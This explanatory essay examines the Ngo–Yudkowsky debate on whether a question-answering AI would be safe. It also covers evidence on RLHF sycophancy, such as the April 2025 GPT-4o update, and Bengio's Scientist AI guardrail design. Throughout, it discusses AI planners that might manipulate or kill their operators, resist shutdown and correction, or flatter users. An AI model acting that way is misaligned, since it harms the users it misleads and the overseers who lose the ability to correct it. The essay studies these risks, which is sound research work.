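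So Ngo and Yudkowsky could agree on every fact about the house planner and still disagree about whether it is consequentialist. For someone using an oracle, Ngo's definition concerns the risk that the system is trying to influence its readers, while Yudkowsky's concerns the risk that the plan is unsafe to follow. A plan can be unsafe even if nothing in the system was trying to influence anyone.

Ngo tried to separate these risks within a single plan, in which one part involves cooperating with whoever carries it out and another involves working against them. He didn't think the parts were different in kind or fully separable, but he thought one might be much larger than the other. Yudkowsky compared this to brewing a potion with "a Good Part and a Bad Part" and hoping to keep only the good. He said the distinction is sharp to people, but the AI has no reason to divide its own thinking that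 way.

Ngo agreed that the categories were only a rough human description. He asked whether training could bias systems just capable enough to do research beyond humanity's abilities towards spending 99% of their time on the problem and 1% on manipulating the people who would carry out the plan. Yudkowsky answered that a system that designs nanomachines and spends 1% of its time on how to kill its operators is lethal. He said the share would have to be so small that the system never finished the thought "if I did X, that would kill the operators".

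Yudkowsky is right that time is a poor measure here, since one completed thought may be enough. But the harm that thought does also depends on the subject. If the house planner spends 1% of its effort on the owners, the result may be a contract clause that any solicitor would notice, whereas everyone might miss the equivalent in a nanotechnology plan.

Ngo also suggested letting the AI output only a short, high-level plan, which would leave less room for manipulation. Yudkowsky replied that he could easily write a safe program of that kind, one that prints "Hey Richard, go save the world!" He said the danger came from how hard the system had to work to find the plan. If humans could save the world by following a short plan, he asked, why hadn't they already thought of it?

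Ngo then proposed comparing how much extra reward a nanoengineering AI would get from starting to model humans with how much it would get from improving at nanoengineering, which researchers could in principle measure. Yudkowsky objected that humans didn't get nuclear power by being rewarded for building power plants. The ability came along with others that evolution did reward, much as learning to drive red cars brings the ability to drive blue ones. This is a good reason to expect that the AI *could* manipulate people, but a weaker reason to expect that it often would, because training can also reward or discourage the use of an ability. When Ngo later summarised Yudkowsky as saying that no training regime would produce the 99% system, Yudkowsky replied that he meant the regimes people would come up with first, in the short time before somebody else destroyed the world. That forecast about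 training doesn't follow from the structure of planning alone.

### The plan as a laser

Soares thought some of Yudkowsky's points had not got through, and on 12 September he restated them in his own notes. He asked readers to imagine a plan for founding a Silicon Valley startup that succeeds virtually every time. It would have to tell the founders how to respond to unforeseen competitors, perhaps including how to find and exploit a rival's weak points. Such a plan needs ways of getting back on course, whether or not a goal-seeking mind wrote it. Its steps must also not undo one another. Someone who trades five oranges for two apples, then the apples for four oranges, has lost an orange for nothing.

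Soares borrowed an image from Yudkowsky and compared a plan whose parts all work together to a laser. To hit a small, distant target, the laser has to refocus in fog and redirect itself around mirrors. But people who switch the AI off act like the fog, and people who change its goal act like a mirror. They want a plan that corrects for every obstacle except them. Soares added that nothing in the mathematics of coherent plans determines which way the laser points. Yudkowsky called this a good analogy, and said it conveyed why an AI that accepts correction runs counter to the nature of powerful planning.

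Soares guessed that Ngo understood all this and perhaps believed it, but disagreed with the next claim, that only laser-like plans are strong enough to save the world. He imagined Ngo citing AlphaGo, GPT and AlphaFold as evidence that people could manage without such plans. Soares himself expected that systems built from shallow patterns would neither save the world nor destroy it.

Ngo said something close to this in an online discussion after Alexander's review. He was responding to a post arguing that the search for an oracle able to say how to cure cancer would probably produce a dangerous AI. Ngo replaced "cure cancer" with other tasks. He thought the argument clearly failed for beating a chess grandmaster and probably failed for the Riemann hypothesis, and he was willing to concede that it worked for taking over the galaxy. He put founding a billion-dollar company, curing cancer and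 solving the alignment problem in between. The argument has the same form for every task, so the form can't show where the danger begins. One commenter suggested that danger depends on how hard a task is and how entangled it is with the real world. Ngo accepted that, but asked why the line should not fall at tasks half or ten times as tricky.

Soares's analogy doesn't settle that question, since a plan can be more or less focused. He expected a sudden change at some level of planning ability, but gave little reason to think it would come below the level needed for the tasks Ngo cared about. Success in mathematics doesn't settle it for curing cancer either, because mathematics is about as isolated from the real world as a hard task can be.

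### Whether people could check the plan

Much therefore depends on the people who read the plan. Rohin Shah, who wrote summaries of alignment research for a newsletter, argued for relying on them in emails from November 2021, which the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) published in *Shah and Yudkowsky on alignment failures*. Shah agreed that high-impact plans require frightening kinds of reasoning. But he argued that an AI that only states its plans would have to be more intelligent to cause a disaster than one that carries them out, because the plan would need to be complicated enough that the people following it didn't realise where it led. He thought there was a real chance that this would keep humanity safe up to the level of intelligence that a pivotal act requires.

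Yudkowsky saw no significant improvement in this design if its plans were powerful enough for humans to save the world with them. If the plans were weaker, he wrote, the AI was "strategically isomorphic to a rock", meaning no more useful than one. Shah had summarised Ngo as saying that narrow AI could save the world but not destroy it, because humans would carry out only the good plans. Ngo did not endorse this. He thought plenty of people would be willing to use such systems for things that could destroy the world.

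In a 2022 list of reasons for pessimism, Yudkowsky claimed that no output of an AGI is both strong enough to save the world and simple enough for humans to check first. He argued that if humans couldn't have made a plan themselves, it must use facts they don't know, so they can't work out everything the plan will do. He compared them to people in the thirteenth century who are shown the design of an air conditioner. Those people could study every part and still not see why the air comes out cold, because the design relies on physics they have never learned. Alexander made the same point by asking his readers how good they were at reading nanomachine schematics.

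This goes too far as a general claim, because checking is often easier than inventing. A person who has failed to solve a crossword clue can usually recognise the answer on seeing it. The thirteenth-century readers could also have overcome their ignorance by experimenting with compressed gases for ten years before they switched anything on. But such tests are good at revealing honest mistakes and much worse at revealing a harmful effect hidden in the plan, and Yudkowsky's timetable doesn't leave ten years for them. Shah's safeguard works best for plans that people can break into small steps and test separately, and worst for MIRI's most concrete example, in which Yudkowsky describes megabytes of instructions for placing trillions of atoms.

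### What selection by approval produces

Sycophancy in chatbots now provides evidence on the problem Ngo predicted before the break, that a planner trained on feedback may learn to please its readers. Sycophancy is the tendency to agree with users or flatter them when the truth would serve them better. Developers commonly train chatbots by reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). People compare pairs of answers, a second model called a reward model learns to predict which answers they prefer, and the chatbot then learns to write answers that the reward model scores highly.

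In April 2025 OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, the model behind ChatGPT, and began withdrawing it three days after completing the release. The update flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the company had added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. It believed that this and other changes had weakened the main reward signal, which had been keeping sycophancy in check. Some expert testers had said the model felt slightly off, but OpenAI released it anyway because the users who tried it seemed to like it.

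This is a clear case of people approving of a system that was serving them badly, even though it only wrote text. It also shows that ordinary monitoring can catch such a fault within days, at least when the system doesn't try to hide it.

One case can't show how strong the effect is in general. Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026), in *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, worked out when training on human preferences makes a model agree more often with a user's false belief. In an idealised version of RLHF, the change in the share of agreeing answers is

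> *p*(1 − *p*)(*A* − *C*) / *Z*

where *p* is the share of agreeing answers before this training, *A* and *C* are the average weights that training gives to agreeing and correcting answers, and *Z* is the average weight over all answers. The weights grow exponentially with the reward model's score. If half the answers agree at first, and *A* is 1.2 while *C* is 0.8, then *Z* is 1 and the share rises from 50% to 60%. If *C* is larger than *A*, the share falls. A model that was already almost certain to correct the user hardly changes, because *p*(1 − *p*) is close to zero.

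Shapira and colleagues tested which case is common, using factual questions in which the user suggests a wrong answer or challenges a right one. They generated 64 agreeing and 64 correcting responses to each question and scored them with publicly available reward models. On roughly 30–40% of the questions, the agreeing responses scored higher on average. They then had a chatbot write several answers to each question and kept the one with the highest score. Choosing from more answers made sycophancy more common on the questions where agreeing responses had scored higher, and less common on the rest.

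These figures are shares of questions, while Ngo's 1% is a share of an AI's effort, so they can't be compared directly. But they support his view that the amount of manipulation depends on the training and that researchers can measure it. They also support Yudkowsky's warning, in his 2022 list, that human raters make systematic errors and that a system will learn these along with the raters' real preferences. When raters are biased towards agreement, stronger selection makes the result worse. Shapira and colleagues derive a penalty that would cancel this effect, but it needs a reliable detector of agreement, and a model trained against an imperfect detector may learn to exploit the detector's mistakes.

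Raters seem to reward flattery only up to a point. Naveed and Fain (2026), in *Mind the Accuracy-Approval Gap*, gave one model four sets of instructions and had about 400 people discuss policy or write emails with it. When a simulated user kept pressing it to accept wrong answers, the version told to put accuracy first was right 82% of the time, against 60% for the version with no special instructions and 9% for the most sycophantic one. People found the accurate version less respectful and less satisfying than any of the others, but they did not rate the most sycophantic version significantly higher than the ordinary one. Selecting by approval would therefore have counted against the most accurate version, without necessarily favouring the most sycophantic one.

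Sycophancy is still very different from what worried Yudkowsky, because a chatbot can agree with its user out of something like habit, without searching for a way to influence anyone. The couple selling their house could also avoid the problem by training their planner on completed sales instead of on their own opinion of its plans. That wouldn't work for a plan to save the world because, as Yudkowsky pointed out in the same list, nobody can run a thousand failed attempts first. The AI's makers would have to rely largely on somebody's judgment of an untried plan.

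## An AI trained only to answer questions

In his document of 25 September 2021, Ngo imagined an AI trained only to answer questions, which it did as well as a human. He argued that it would have difficulty matching humans at other real-world tasks without training on them. He thought this would be much closer in difficulty to teaching chimpanzees to do science than to teaching adult humans to reason about a new abstract subject.

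Suppose such an AI answers questions about running a bakery as well as an experienced baker does. Yudkowsky thought that an AI with enough understanding to give those answers would also have most of what it needed to run the bakery. Ngo expected it to be bad at the job, because it had never been trained to use its understanding to get things done. If Ngo was right, this kind of oracle would be safer than an agent even if nobody checked its answers, because it would lack practice at acting.

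### Chimpanzees and scientists

Ngo expected Yudkowsky to argue that a system built on memorised patterns would need a sharp change in how it thinks before it could tackle open scientific problems, and to cite human evolution as the main example of such a change. Ngo doubted that human evolution had involved one, because human and chimpanzee brains are very similar and the two lines separated too recently for evolution to have redesigned much. He preferred to explain human success by three more modest differences. Humans have bigger brains. They also have a range of small adaptations in motivation and attention, such as infants' focus on language and mimicry, which make them much better at learning from others. Finally, they grow up in a rich culture with a great deal to learn.

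On this account, chimpanzees are fairly intelligent, but evolution never selected their intelligence for economically useful skills. A talent for technology is much more useful to an animal that can build on what earlier generations discovered. Ngo thought chimpanzees' ancestors had little to build on because culture accumulates only when each generation copies the last accurately.

AIs, by contrast, learn from human culture from the start, so Ngo did not expect later systems to improve suddenly by acquiring it. Carl Shulman commented that a sudden improvement could have other causes, such as fewer mistakes in long chains of reasoning. An AI that gets each step right 99% of the time will complete a 100-step task without error only 37% of the time, but at 99.9% per step it will succeed 90% of the time. A question-answerer that became slightly more reliable might therefore become a much better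 agent.

To test his explanation, Ngo imagined chimpanzees with the human adaptations for culture and cooperation. He predicted that, if raised as humans are, they could do manual jobs and perhaps operate machinery. He found the results from Washoe, a chimpanzee raised in a human family, moderately impressive but very uncertain. He then imagined a species with a chimpanzee's general intelligence that was as well adapted to abstract reasoning as chimpanzees are to physical survival, perhaps because it had evolved somewhere that rewarded only intellectual contributions. He claimed that this species would be superhuman at research and could explore new areas of science as easily as chimpanzees find their way through unfamiliar terrain. He admitted that the thought experiment was "pretty weird" and might not add much to existing intuitions about AI.

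The argument is weakest in its step from chimpanzees to oracles. Beth Barnes, an AI safety researcher, commented that predicting the world and influencing it seem much more alike than surviving in a chimpanzee society and doing science. Ngo answered that even if she was right, her point didn't support Yudkowsky's stronger claim that all these tasks are fairly similar for a general intelligence. Barnes replied that she was disagreeing with Ngo, not defending Yudkowsky.

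Ngo's answer does not refute her objection. The AI needs a model of the bakery's customers to predict how many would leave if bread cost more. It can then choose a price by running the same model at several prices and comparing the results. A chimpanzee that is good at finding fruit can't learn chemistry by such a simple step. But a baker also has to notice that the oven is failing, recover from a bad week and spot a dishonest supplier, and answering questions gives less practice at those tasks.

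Yudkowsky offered no rival account of the gap between chimpanzees and humans. He said he had a detailed picture of which abilities AIs still lacked, but would not publish a convincing list of what to add to build AGI. Ngo asked how they could make progress on the point without spreading dangerous information, and the document contains no answer.

### The word "oracle"

The first version of Ngo's claim was about "human-level oracle AGIs". Yudkowsky asked what that meant. He said it surely didn't mean an AI that produces plans without carrying them out, because such an AI becomes an agent as soon as someone adds a switch that routes its outputs to a motor. He complained that people usually define oracles so superficially that building one would still require all the machinery of an AGI, and compared this to asking for an AI that drives only red cars.

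Ngo removed the word "oracle" and referred instead to an AI trained only to answer questions. Yudkowsky said his reply applied equally to this version. He asked "what restricted question set do you imagine suffices to save the world" without producing machinery inside the AI that generalises dangerously. Ngo did not answer in the document.

The new wording changes the argument somewhat. "Oracle" describes a system's output, which someone can quickly change by attaching a motor. Ngo's replacement describes how the system learned, which stays the same when the motor is attached. Attaching it shows that the system could act, but not that it would act well.

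Yudkowsky's question is harder to avoid. If users are allowed to ask anything, they can ask "What should the bakery do next?" every five minutes and follow each answer. The AI would then be running the bakery just by answering questions. Restricting the questions would prevent this, but someone would have to specify which questions are still allowed and what the answers would achieve.

### Three ways of training an AI

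Ngo expected three kinds of training to contribute to AGI:

- **Self-supervised training** teaches an AI to predict parts of existing text, code or video. It might learn to fill in missing lines of a bakery's accounts.
- **Task-based reinforcement learning** rewards an AI for doing well at bounded tasks, probably as judged by people. It might earn a reward for drawing up next week's flour order.
- **Open-ended reinforcement learning** rewards an AI for achieving long-term goals in a rich environment. It might run a simulated bakery for ten years and earn a reward based on what the business is then worth.

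Ngo assigned most of his probability of catastrophe to AGIs trained mainly in the third way. The bakery example shows why. Over ten years, it helps to accumulate money, outmanoeuvre competitors and prevent anyone from closing the business, but none of this is necessary for placing a good flour order.

Ngo thought a disaster from open-ended training was a long way off, because real long-term projects give feedback very slowly and sufficiently rich simulations would be hard to build. By the time developers overcame these obstacles, he thought, AIs trained on bounded tasks would have changed the strategic situation considerably. Yudkowsky agreed that "years, plural" remained at the current rate of progress, but doubted that anyone could see much further ahead. He did not expect simulations to hold developers back, because setting a hard problem generally takes less effort than solving it.

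He also thought that any safety in task-based training came mostly or entirely from the tasks being bounded, rather than from human feedback. An oracle trained on people's ratings has little reason to learn long-term strategy if its developers reward each answer separately. But if they reward it for how a user's life has gone after a year of advice, they have moved towards the third kind of training, even though the AI still only outputs answers.

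### How language models became agents

Language models began with the first kind of training, and it produced more than many researchers expected. On the podcast Manifold, Ngo recalled that DeepMind's leaders had believed intelligence required "grounded, embodied data", so the company did very little work on language while he was there. But GPT-3 learned from text, and given a couple of examples, it could often perform a task that a user had just made up. This supports Ngo's view that a system can gain considerable general ability without acting in the world.

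GPT-3 could also write plans. In an interview recorded a few weeks before ChatGPT's release in 2022, Ngo told 80,000 Hours that he had asked GPT-3 what it would do if it were an AI in a certain situation. It produced a range of strategies, which surprised him. He still saw a clear difference between writing a plan and acting on it, but thought the two were much closer than people had expected a few years earlier. He saw no barrier to models carrying out longer and longer plans once developers gave them access to computers and trained them in more realistic settings. This view is closer to Barnes's than Ngo's earlier comparison with chimpanzees was.

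Further training supplied much of what was missing. OpenAI first used reinforcement learning from human feedback to make its InstructGPT models follow instructions better than the text predictors they were built from, but these models still mostly answered one request at a time. Developers later rewarded models for solving hard problems and completing tasks with many steps, such as fixing a program and running it to check the fix. Today's agents are mainly trained through text prediction followed by reinforcement learning on tasks.

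Ngo was therefore right that knowing how to do something was not enough, and that practice at acting made a large difference. But the chimpanzee comparison exaggerated how hard the transition would be. Nobody has turned a chimpanzee into a scientist by teaching it, whereas developers turned text predictors into useful agents within a few years by training the same kind of network further.

If one of today's leading language models could control a humanoid robot, that would at first seem like stronger evidence against Ngo's view, because moving a body is very different from answering questions.

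It would not be a clean test of Ngo's claim, though, because he was describing an AI trained only to answer questions. Developers now train their leading models extensively on tasks in which the model acts, observes the result and corrects itself. Controlling a robot requires the same cycle. The model's success could come from what it learned by predicting text, from practice as an agent or from both, and no one could tell which from the score alone.

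A better experiment would start with two copies of one text-trained model. Researchers would train the first only on questions and answers, and the second also on tasks such as coding and browsing. They would then have both copies control the robot and measure how much more training each needed to reach the same score. If the first copy needed only a little more than the second, Barnes would be right. The experiment would still be imperfect, because the original training text would include many step-by-step records of people acting.

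Ngo's later remarks on autonomy are consistent with part of his original view. He told Manifold that robustness and autonomy seemed to be taking longer than people had thought. An AI running a company, for instance, has to keep making good decisions for months while very intelligent people may be trying to cheat it. He expected how long AIs can work competently to keep rising gradually for another 10 to 15 years. He also called Yudkowsky's core argument, that people should be extremely careful when building something smarter than themselves, solid but not detailed enough to rely on too heavily. He was not renewing the case for oracles in these remarks, and he had told 80,000 Hours that he found it hard to see how a system could run a company without some kind of planning and reasoning about the world.

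### Scientist AI

A model trained to predict the next word may also learn to imitate human drives such as self-preservation. *Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor* (Bengio, Richardson and colleagues, 2026) cites *The alignment problem from a deep learning perspective*, a 2022 paper by Ngo, Lawrence Chan and Sören Mindermann, for this warning. If it is right, an AI trained only on text could have something like a motive to act, even if it had no practice at acting.

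Yoshua Bengio, who won the Turing Award, computer science's highest honour, has led the fullest recent attempt to design a question-answering AI without such motives. *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (Bengio, Cohen and colleagues, including Mindermann, 2025) calls the design Scientist AI. In June 2025 Bengio launched a nonprofit, LawZero, to build it (Booth, 2025, *Most-Cited Computer Expert Wants to Make AI More Trustworthy*).

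The 2025 design has two parts. A world model generates theories that could explain the data, and an inference machine uses those theories to answer questions. Neither part commits itself to one theory. The inference machine averages over them, giving more weight to those that the data support better:

> P(answer | question, data) = the sum, over all theories, of P(theory | data) × P(answer | question, theory)

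This matters most when the AI serves as a guardrail, checking the actions of a less trustworthy agent. Suppose an agent at a water company proposes to raise the pressure in a pipe. Based on the records, there is a 90% chance that the company replaced the pipe recently. The chance of a burst is 1% if it did and 60% if it didn't, so the overall chance is 0.9 × 1% + 0.1 × 60%, or 6.9%. A company that tolerates a risk of 5% would block the action, but a system that considered only the more likely theory would report a risk of 1% and allow it.

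Bengio and colleagues also want human scientists to use the AI for their research, including research on building superintelligence safely. They argue that its predictions can guide the choice of experiments without a reinforcement-learning agent. In the 2021 debate, designing experiments was the step that required an AI scientist to plan. Bengio's team would have the AI estimate what each experiment is likely to show, and leave any choice between experiments to something or someone else.

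The 2026 paper explains how the AI could learn from human writing without learning to behave like the writers. If a story contains a robot that begs not to be switched off, an ordinary language model learns to produce such pleas. Scientist AI's training data would record that a character in a particular story said this, and the AI would learn to explain why the words are there. It would also have to estimate whether each claim in the data is true, so users could ask it what is true instead of what a person would say.

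Training would also not depend on the effects of the AI's answers. Bengio and colleagues call this "consequence-invariant" training. Developers could not reward the AI because a user liked an answer, which is how chatbots learned to flatter. They also could not choose between two versions of the AI by how well their predictions turned out after release, because a version can improve its record by making its predictions come true.

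Even an honest predictor can give answers that affect what they describe. If it tells the public that a bank will probably fail, depositors may withdraw their money and cause the failure, though a reassuring answer might have been just as accurate. Bengio and colleagues propose that ordinary code around the predictor choose between such answers, using written rules that people can inspect. The same code would withhold any answer that the predictor estimated would raise the probability of a specified harm too far. The system as a whole would therefore still have some consequentialism, in a place its designers know.

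Their main theorem limits the chance that training produces a dangerous predictor:

> P(dangerous predictor) ≤ *C* × *R*

If the possible predictors are grouped by how well they would score in training, *R* is the largest share of dangerous ones in any group before training starts. *C* is the largest factor by which training could multiply that share. If one predictor in a million were dangerous and training made such predictors at most 100 times more common, the chance of getting one would be at most 1 in 10,000. Bengio and colleagues expect *R* to be tiny because a serious catastrophe would require the predictor to underestimate harm in a coordinated way across many questions. They expect *C* to be small because nothing in the training rewards that coordination.

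The multiplication is correct, but the paper argues for the small values without measuring them. Yudkowsky's "deep problem-solving patterns" are in effect a reason to fear that *C* is large. If predicting a complicated world accurately requires general machinery for pursuing goals, training could favour dangerous predictors without ever rewarding harm. Bengio and colleagues reply that such machinery would have to appear in the AI's stated reasoning or cause a pattern of errors that training would penalise, but they acknowledge that some of what a network knows may never appear in words. They also specify what converting ordinary text into labelled claims must achieve, but do not provide a finished method for doing it.

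As of late 2026, Scientist AI has a mathematical case and a research programme, but no version at the scale of the leading models. LawZero's *An AI that Predicts but has no Hidden Agenda* (2026), the statement that accompanied the paper, proposes experiments to test the assumptions and notes that the argument doesn't cover deliberate misuse, isolated honest mistakes or agents built on top of the predictor. In April the interviewer Rob Wiblin reported that LawZero had raised about $35 million, while a frontier model would need billions. Bengio hoped the design would be more capable than existing ones, but Wiblin doubted this because, if it were true, companies would be investing in the design. Bengio answered that he had not yet published the mathematics and that competition kept companies focused on small changes to their existing systems.

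Bengio told Wiblin that he had presented his predictors as "safe oracles", but that people were demanding agents, so he plans to build one next. The agent would use the predictor to estimate how likely each possible action is to achieve the user's goal while also meeting a safety goal, and would act on those estimates. Bengio would thus be deliberately adding the switch and motor that Yudkowsky described. He believes he can extend the safety guarantees to the agent, but the 2026 paper does not do so.

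The design answers one part of Yudkowsky's question better than Ngo did, because it offers a specific reason why the machinery inside a question-answerer might not become dangerous, and experiments could prove that reason wrong. The predictor is supposed to assess any statement that is true or false, so the design doesn't restrict the questions in general. The guardrail comes closest to a restricted set, because it needs only questions about how likely an action is to cause a particular harm.

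Whether that would "save the world" depends on who uses it. A guardrail can stop an agent only if the people running the agent have installed one, and Bengio pointed out to Wiblin that someone who wanted AIs to replace humanity could remove it. Bengio now thinks a small group using AI to seize power may be even more likely than an accidental loss of control. He proposes that countries agree to develop advanced AI safely, share its benefits and never use it to dominate others.
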